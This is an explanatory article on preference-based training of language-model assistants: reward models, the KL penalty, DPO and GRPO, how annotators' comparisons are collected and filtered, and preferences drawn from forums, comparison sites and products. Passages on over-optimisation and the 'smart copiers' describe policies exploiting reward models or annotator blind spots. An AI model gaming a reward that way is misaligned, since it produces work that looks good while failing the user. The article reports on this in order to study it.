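# Preference-based training of language-model assistants across different kinds of task

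## How preference-based training works and how its range of tasks grew

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same request is better. Developers first train the model on a very large body of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the method. Turning this model into an assistant takes further stages of training, and preference-based training has been a standard one since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

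The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. A reader can usually choose the better of two summaries or the kinder of two replies, even though no formula can. Asking people to compare texts also works better than asking them to score each one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in tests on artificial tasks.

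### From a comparison to a trained policy

The usual form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to answer requests, or prompts, by having it imitate responses that people wrote. Suppose a prompt then asks for a summary of a forum post. The model writes two summaries, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. An annotator, a person hired to compare or rate responses, marks the better one. Many such choices make up the preference data.

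Annotators cannot judge responses as fast as a model produces them during training. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human choices per task, while their model produced two million responses in a training run. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which response an annotator would choose. They usually build it by copying the language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. This is called a scalar reward model.

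A rule from statistics connects these numbers with the annotators' choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

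If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over the preference data:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores A 1.0 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on the comparisons it gets wrong.

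Because only the gaps between scores matter, a score's absolute level has no meaning of its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For an assistant with many uses, the comparisons therefore can't establish whether a bug fix scored 3.0 is as good as a story scored 3.0. The rule also can't represent lasting disagreement among annotators. It predicts a 73% preference for A both when each of a hundred annotators would choose A 73% of the time and when 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

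In the last stage the language model itself changes. It now goes by the name of policy. It receives prompts, writes responses and collects scores from the reward model, and the algorithm shifts its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without a restraint, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

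$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In practice, the penalty on a single response is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 from its score.

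Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It helps keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of loosening the penalty, they trained policies with different values of β and asked annotators to compare the summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher reward-model scores were worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

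The benefit of the penalty itself is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that replaced human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model, so that the researchers could track true quality throughout training. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the score on the reward model used for training but did not measurably raise the gold-standard score. This suggests that stopping training early might work as well as the penalty.

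The objective has an exact solution. Under the ideal policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, an extra point of score makes a response about seven times as probable relative to the others. A response that the starting model would almost never write needs a very high score to appear at all, so the method depends on starting with a capable model.

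Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on fixed preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution for the optimal policy so that the score in the Bradley–Terry loss is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities for a response. Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

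*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful response is 0.75 above average before this division. GRPO uses the group average in place of the extra network that earlier algorithms used to estimate the expected reward.

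In best-of-N sampling, the system samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. The output still moves away from that of the starting model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL distance as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. Best-of-N sampling can over-optimise too.

### From story openings to general assistants

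In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of the agents' play. Lambert treats this work as the main starting point for preference-based training. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the technique to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2.

The simpler task was to continue a short excerpt from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid description. Annotators saw four continuations and picked the best. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model 88% of the time for tone and 86% for description. Quadrupling the data brought no clear improvement.

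The same method worked less well on summarisation. The team collected 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and news articles, but the training produced what they called "smart copiers". The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, and they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text even better. The instructions had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. The team concluded that the annotators had measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

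Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models, about 65,000 comparisons and much closer contact with the annotators. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the largest policy by about five points, to roughly 65%. The team expected the method to work for any task where people can compare samples, including dialogue, translation and music.

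Preference-based training then expanded from single tasks to general assistants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described an Anthropic system that people could use for any text-based task, including coding. People were shown two responses and asked to choose the more helpful and honest one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied the full RLHF procedure to such an assistant. They mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They collected a separate set of comparisons for harmlessness, in which annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of the two worked.

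The same year OpenAI applied the method to the requests of paying customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained a family of models called InstructGPT in the three steps that became the standard recipe: imitation of written examples on about 13,000 prompts, a reward model from rankings on 33,000, and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and contractors sorted them by use:

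| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Researchers had developed much of the method on summarisation, which made up only about 4% of requests. Public collections of language tasks also differed from this mix, since they leaned towards classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. However, the table reflects only the requests of that time. More than 96% of the prompts were in English, code has no row of its own,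 and Playground users did not represent the wider public.

Later recipes gave code and mathematics a much larger role. Lambert describes an open recipe from 2024, Tülu 3, that used about a million preference pairs and then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers a program could check. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and merging their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

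### What sets one task family apart from another

InstructGPT's categories group requests by what the user wants done, which is a poor guide to how the responses should be judged. "Generation", for example, would include both a bedtime story and a legal notice, which have to meet different standards. For preference-based training, a more useful unit is the task family, a group of tasks that share what makes a response good and who can judge it. Families also differ in whether anyone can check an answer without asking people which response they prefer.

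When a programmer pastes in a function that crashes on an empty list and asks for a fix, the better response is above all the one that makes the function work without breaking anything else. A small, readable change is a further merit. Annotators need to know the programming language to judge the fix by reading it, and those who don't may well favour the response with the longer explanation. But a computer can run tests on the code, which provides a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by a check without using preferences.

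Preference comparisons may add little where answers can be checked as right or wrong. Askell and colleagues compared models that learned from comparisons with models that learned by imitating good examples. On tasks with many grades of quality, such as summaries, the models trained on comparisons were clearly more accurate at picking out good answers. There was hardly any difference on pass-or-fail tasks, such as judging whether Python code passes its tests. The study tested how well models recognised good answers, not how well they produced them. However, developers of models for mathematics have since also relied on checks instead of comparisons. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correct answers. It also omits the KL penalty, to encourage exploration, which is easier to defend when no learned reward model can mislead the policy.

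Tasks in the same subject can belong to different families. If the same programmer asks for the design of a library that other people will use for years, there are few tests to run, so experienced engineers must judge the design, and they may disagree.

A story has even less that can be checked. One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program could perhaps confirm that the bear gets home, but the story's quality depends on voice, surprise and pace, and on the reader. Comparisons are easy to collect because almost anyone can say which story they prefer, but a parent, a children's editor and a hired annotator may want different stories, and none of them would be wrong. Averaging their choices favours the story that the fewest people dislike, which may not be anyone's favourite.

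A user might ask an assistant with a browser to arrange three days in Lisbon within a budget. The assistant searches, opens pages, compares trains and hotels, and perhaps fills in a booking form. A response is better if the trip is cheaper or more convenient, and if the assistant did not pay for anything without permission. The traveller knows best whether the plan suits them. An annotator who sees only the finished itinerary can miss that the Sunday train does not run, and would have to go through the pages the assistant visited to find out. The plan can be checked against prices and timetables, but only until they change.

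Agent work of this kind is also hard to fit into the standard form of RLHF. As Lambert describes it, the model gives one response to each prompt and receives one score, and nothing it writes affects what it reads next. In a browser, however, every click changes the next page, and a single score at the end doesn't show which click went wrong.

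## Collecting comparisons from hired annotators

Developers who build preference data with hired annotators choose prompts, sample responses to them, design the rating task, recruit the annotators and decide how to handle disagreements between them. These choices determine which kinds of task the data covers and whose judgement it records.

Three datasets show how collecting comparisons changed as assistants took on more kinds of task. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors judge every kind of request for training InstructGPT. In 2023, Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for its assistant Llama 2-Chat. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 people worked on it, in separate pools for general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks.

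### Prompts and responses

OpenAI wanted to train InstructGPT on customers' requests, but at first it had few suitable ones because customers rarely gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which was built to continue text. Annotators therefore wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for access. Customers eventually supplied 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, which kept heavy users from dominating the data.

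Meta had its annotators write the prompts. They began with simple ones and moved on to harder requests and new skills as the model improved. This lets a developer target known weaknesses, but the prompts reflect what annotators think to ask.

NVIDIA took prompts from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. It used WildChat for general and scientific prompts, and ShareGPT, an older collection that ends in April 2023, for code and multilingual prompts. Python accounts for 38% of the code tasks and Chinese for 30% of the multilingual ones. All the code prompts are written in English.

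The annotators also had to skip many kinds of task, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, tasks that needed internet access or an attached file, and tasks with answers of more than 2,000 words. These rules make the work safer and quicker to judge, but they leave a dataset built for variety with no agent work, no research with live sources and little of the advice people seek from professionals.

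It matters which models produce the responses that annotators compare. Most of the InstructGPT responses came from models trained only by imitation. Meta sampled each pair from two different versions of its model. It collected new comparisons every week with the latest versions, because a reward model can lose accuracy on responses unlike those it learned from. As the responses improved, annotators more often called the difference within a pair negligible.

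Wang and colleagues instead used 17 models from several developers and paired two different ones on each prompt. Using a reward model trained on this data with a new policy carries the risk that Meta's weekly collection was meant to reduce. The team also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in each conversation with turns from these models. This occasionally made a conversation unnatural, though a check of about a hundred suggested that this was rare.

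### From rankings to graded comparisons

InstructGPT's annotators used two screens. On the first, they scored the overall quality of one response at a time from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On the second, they ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt, with ties allowed.

Having annotators rank several responses yields many comparisons for little reading. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

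The pairs taken from a single ranking are not independent. If an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and puts A first only because they missed an invented fact, that one oversight can spoil all three of the six pairs that involve A. The pairs also hold less information than the same number of independent comparisons could. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of the 362,880 possible orders.

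Ouyang and colleagues found that this caused trouble in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could take part in K − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass: it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

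Here the sum runs over the pairs, w is the response ranked higher in each pair, and l is the one ranked lower. The reward model now scores each response once, so nine scores are enough for all 36 comparisons. Averaging also gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four. The team dropped ties, so the reward model's training data left out cases where an annotator found two responses equally good.

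A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. Meta's annotators saw only two responses, had to choose one, and then rated how much better it was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta preferred this simpler task because it allowed a greater variety of prompts for the same effort.

Meta also used the grades in the training loss by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two scores. For a gap of 1.0, a margin of 1 for a significantly better response raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. The grades were more useful for showing which pairs were hard to judge. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choices on 81% of the pairs they had marked as significantly different, but on only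 55% of those marked as negligibly different, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

NVIDIA's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and also rated its complexity and length. They then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid. They also had to explain their preference in 10 to 50 words.

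The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The second gives the right date and city but names England. Annotators should prefer the first, despite its two errors, because the user asked about the winner.

Annotators were told to consider length only to break ties, and then to lean towards the shorter response. Even so, the preferred responses were on average 9% longer than the rejected ones in the general tasks and 19% longer in the code tasks. The longer responses may have contained more useful content, but a reward model could still learn to score responses higher for length alone.

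Developers can also give annotators different standards for training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The second standard was closer to what the team cared about. Applying it in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which the team left for later work.

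### What specialists change

OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test did not measure skill in programming, mathematics or science. OpenAI generally instructed annotators to skip tasks beyond their expertise, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

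Meta also selected for agreement with its own staff. In one of its four tests, candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Tests like these remove careful people who disagree with the staff as well as careless ones, so high agreement later is partly a result of hiring.

For HelpSteer3, two vendors recruited annotators with different qualifications for different tasks. Scale AI ran the general, science and code pools, and Translated ran the multilingual pool.

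| Pool | Comparisons | Special entry requirement | Most common locations of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

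A new entry requirement for annotators can therefore change more than their expertise. The annotators who judge code live in different countries from those who judge general writing, and they may differ in other ways that affect their preferences.

InstructGPT contractors each ranked responses to more than 800 training prompts on average, and the researchers could settle hard cases in a shared chat room. Annotators for the NVIDIA dataset averaged only about 20 to 30 judgements each, counting only the comparisons that were kept. With so many annotators each making so few judgements, consistency depends much more on written instructions and later filtering.

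Specialist annotators can also follow instructions that would be useless to other pools. Programmers had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. This makes sense for software that other people will maintain, but it means that the preferred response depends on more than whether the code works. Annotators' written reasons reflect such differences. Among science annotators, 62% used words connected with correctness, compared with 49% in the general pool. Programmers mentioned length or detail most often, in 38% of cases.

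In the multilingual pool, annotators had to penalise responses in the wrong language. An English reply to a Chinese prompt lost two of the five points for clarity, while a Japanese reply lost four. The reason given in the guidelines was that users could be expected to know English. That would be a poor assumption for many of the people who most need an assistant in their own language, and it entered the data through a rule rather than through any preference annotators expressed.

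The two vendors' annotators used the rating scale differently. Ratings from Scale AI's pools clustered around −2 and +2, meaning that one response was clearly better, while Translated's clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the models' answers therefore more alike. The age of the prompts can't fully explain the difference, because the code prompts came from the same old collection and still received strong ratings. But no task went to both vendors, so the effect of the vendor can't be separated from the effect of the task. If a developer uses a loss that depends on the strength of a preference, as Meta did, differences in how vendors' annotators use the scale could give one task family more weight than another.

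How much the specialists improved the data is also uncertain. The other pools had to skip tasks that required code, so no code comparisons were judged by both programmers and generalists. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having very strong models. This suggests the companies considered expert judgements worth paying for, but it doesn't measure what those judgements add.

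Expert data is also less useful if the experts consult a chatbot. NVIDIA's annotators were allowed to check facts with a search engine but not to use language models, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. One reason for such a ban is that a language model used as a judge may favour responses like its own. The team does not report how many annotators broke the rule, and compliance is hard to verify when people work remotely.

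### What agreement figures measure

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, whereas random guessing between two responses would give 50% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues reported almost the same rate, 73%, for researchers judging summaries. A separate group of InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%.

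An average agreement rate of 72.6% between annotators could arise in very different ways. Each annotator might pick the better response about 84% of the time on every comparison, with independent mistakes. Alternatively, all annotators might agree on 45% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 55%. Collecting several judgements of each comparison would help distinguish these cases, because they would reveal a right answer in the first case but show in the second that over half the comparisons have no answer everyone accepts. To save money, however, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

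Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The small drop is reassuring, although all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

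For HelpSteer3, between three and five people judged each comparison independently. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O is how often two annotators gave the ratings i and j to the same comparison, and E is how often this would happen if their ratings were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the labels are treated as ordinary numbers, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1, even though the annotators chose opposite winners in both cases.

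The reported values are very high: 0.86 for the multilingual tasks and about 0.90 for each of the other three groups. However, the team calculated them after filtering, which had three steps:

1. They removed any comparison that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response.
2. They kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the rest.
3. They removed the comparison if those three ratings still differed by more than two points.

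The final label is the average of the three remaining ratings, rounded to a whole number. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the filter keeps the first three and the label becomes −2, a clear preference for the first response. The label doesn't reflect the ratings of the two annotators who strongly preferred the second response.

With five valid ratings, the third step never removes anything. At least three of the five annotators must prefer the same response, and three ratings on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. A three-to-two split is therefore always kept and appears as agreement. The remaining ratings can disagree about the winner only if they include both −1 and +1. Such comparisons average out to zero, and the team left those out when training reward models. The procedure therefore guarantees that the three remaining annotators agree on the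 winner in every comparison used to train a reward model.

This can produce a high kappa even from random ratings. If three annotators each picked one of the six ratings at random, 28% of their comparisons would pass the filter, and kappa among those would be about 0.83. With five random annotators, every comparison would pass and kappa would be about 0.89, the figure reported for the whole dataset.

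The real annotators were not guessing, since reward models trained on their choices do well on separate tests with known answers. But the reported kappa can't show how careful they were. Agreement before filtering and the number of comparisons removed from each pool would be much more informative, and Wang and colleagues report neither. They attribute the high kappa to recruitment, quality control and filtering, without separating the effects.

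Even the lower kappa for multilingual tasks is hard to interpret. Translated's annotators gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale, so chance alone would have produced smaller differences between them. The same amount of disagreement therefore gives a lower kappa.

### When competent people differ

Wang and colleagues removed comparisons with large disagreements because they took these as signs that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Discarding the outlying ratings can make either problem worse.

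Suppose four programmers compare two fixes for a function that crashes on an empty list. Three prefer the fix with the clearer explanation and rate it +1, +2 and +2. The fourth tries it, finds the function still crashes, and rates it −3. The filter discards the −3, the only rating based on whether the code works. For a task like this, the team would do better to run a test or ask the annotators to discuss the case, since a single expert may be right when the majority is wrong.

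Five readers can split three to two between two stories without any of them making a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. But the filtered data records only the majority's choice, as if it were a clear win, so training keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap. The reward model may become too confident about stories that appeal to a narrow majority, and it cannot learn that many readers preferred the other story.

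The rule about invalid responses avoids arbitrary choices between two failures, but it also biases the data towards tasks that models in 2024 could already do. The guidelines told annotators to reject both responses if neither gave a correct answer, and a single rejection was enough to remove the comparison. A mathematics problem that both models got wrong should therefore never reach the reward model.

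Filtering is still well justified, because some outlying ratings come from people who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, and a single score can't represent several opinions. A developer could instead keep every rating and train on the proportion of annotators who preferred each response, which would preserve the difference between a unanimous choice and a narrow one. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the people a response affects most, such as members of a minority group that it describes. Either approach requires several judgements per comparison, and for code or science each judgement takes an expert's time.

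## Preferences taken from users, forums and other models

Developers can also take preferences from people who already had a reason to judge a response, such as forum readers and product users, or from language models. These sources supply far more data than hired annotators and cover tasks that annotators often have to skip, including medical and legal advice. However, it is difficult to work out what each kind of judgement measures.

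### Forum votes

On a question-and-answer forum, several people answer the same question and readers vote the answers up or down. Two answers with different scores look much like a preference pair.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) contains 385,563 such pairs from 18 forums on the discussion site Reddit. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Early comments tend to score higher because more readers see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and treats that comment as preferred. Suppose one cook answers a question about freezing dough at nine o'clock and gets 40 points, and another answers at noon and gets 60. The noon answer is the preferred response. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave the pair out, because the earlier answer may have scored higher only because more people saw it.

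This rule means that the first comment on a post can never be preferred, however good it is, and the last can never be rejected. A reward model could therefore learn to favour whatever is typical of late comments, such as corrections of earlier answers.

The rule also does not correct for Reddit's display of scores. A high score attracts more upvotes, so the result can differ from what readers would choose if they voted independently. The team also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Moderators of the history forum expect citations, but most comments elsewhere have none.

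For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They sampled two answers with different net votes for each pair, and counted the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. Any difference in score was enough to make a pair, so an answer could win only because it was posted earlier and more people saw it.

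The two teams disagree about pairs with narrow vote margins. The Stanford team suggests keeping only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, which improved its predictions of votes on a cooking forum. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on pairs grouped by the gap in votes and found little difference between the groups on most outside tests. The exception was RewardBench, where accuracy was 79.9% after training on gaps of one or two votes and 84% to 86% after training on wider gaps. A wide margin may make votes easier to predict without making them a much better guide to quality elsewhere.

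Forums cover tasks that annotators miss. The Stanford data has 23,287 pairs from a legal advice forum and 7,219 from a medical one. But a quarter of the pairs come from cooking and baking forums, and the team left out forums that are entirely about personal experience. Stack Exchange has more than 170 smaller sections, but most of its content is about programming or mathematics.

People also wrote all the answers in both datasets, so a reward model trained only on them must later score model-written text, which it has not seen. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the Stanford data. After correcting for length, they found no meaningful improvement over the starting model.

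### Public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and Arena has released some of them as datasets.

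*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflects who chooses to use the site and who chooses to vote. Voters also have no guidelines. They know better than an annotator what they wanted from the prompt, but people who ask a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble checking it.

The prompts cover many topics, but a large share concern programming. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's own paper, sorted prompts into 600 topic clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, grouped small clusters under broader headings. They studied 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development.

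Many visitors were also trying the models out. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of them even though the replies often hardly differed. Another 205 prompts were about how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a question users like to test models with.

Jung and colleagues also checked how well voters recognised correct mathematics. They had two language models grade the answers and kept the 2,143 cases in which the graders agreed. In 23% of these, one response was correct and the other was wrong, and voters chose the correct one 74% of the time. Their mistakes included calculations with discounts, taxes or square roots. In another 67%, both responses were correct, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. About 800 votes therefore favoured one correct answer over another, while only about 365 favoured a correct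 answer over a wrong one. A reward model trained on these votes would learn more about styles of explanation than about correctness.

A model's popularity also varies by task. The ranking of models for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Three of Anthropic's Claude models were in the top five for these tasks, although none was in the overall top 20. Training on all the votes together gives such demanding work little weight, because lighter requests are far more common.

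*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topic labels, perhaps because many schools use the site. Law accounts for 3.5% and health for 3.2%.

The team expects few work-related or sensitive requests because the site may publish any prompt, which discourages people from pasting in a contract or a medical letter. The published dataset leaves out any conversation in which a filter detects personal data, which removes about 5% of conversations. Visitors may also write shorter, simpler prompts than they would for a real task, since they have come to test the models. Responses from proprietary models, and from some open ones, are available only for analysis and evaluation,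 not training.

Specialised comparison sites attract different requests. On *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that can search the web, the most common topics were technology comparisons (22%) and market analysis (12%).

### Studies that recruit users

Researchers can also recruit people to talk to several models, which lets them record whose preferences they are collecting. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their background and values, then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The team gave no guidelines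 on what makes a good response.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count about 1,400 users, 21 models and 57,900 preference pairs in Kirk and colleagues' conversation data. Kirk and colleagues steered most conversations towards values and disagreement, which isn't how the participants normally used language models. Among participants who had used one before, 49% had used it for research overviews, 37% for professional work and 27% for programming. The models were also told to keep their answers to 50 words, partly so that length would not affect the ratings, which left little room for code, reports or stories. All the participants spoke English.

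Even a well-chosen group of people can express preferences only between the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The researchers had selected the responses to express different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their responses nearly always favoured secular values and individual autonomy. This range of values covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

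A user who writes that they are struggling with a loss may want comfort from their faith, but a comparison can't capture that preference if every response is secular. In one study, sampling four responses in the usual way produced at least one that expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking a model to write four responses representing "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

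The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The English subset that Verhoeven and colleagues studied has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users. That is nearly 180 pairs per person, compared with about 40 in PRISM, partly because choosing the best of four responses yields three pairs. Responses that differ in values are useful for learning about advice and opinion, but for a bug fix, the responses need to differ in whether the code works.

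### Feedback inside a product

People using a product bring it their real tasks, including private ones they would never post on a public site. The feedback they leave is harder to interpret than a comparison. A thumbs-up concerns a single response, so it doesn't show whether another would have been better. If the user edits a draft, the original and the edited version can be compared as a pair, although the user may have changed only what was quickest to fix. Asking for another response may mean that the first was bad, or that the user wants a second idea for a birthday present. Feedback also tends to come before the user can judge the result. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can press thumbs-up that evening, months before they know whether the advice was good.

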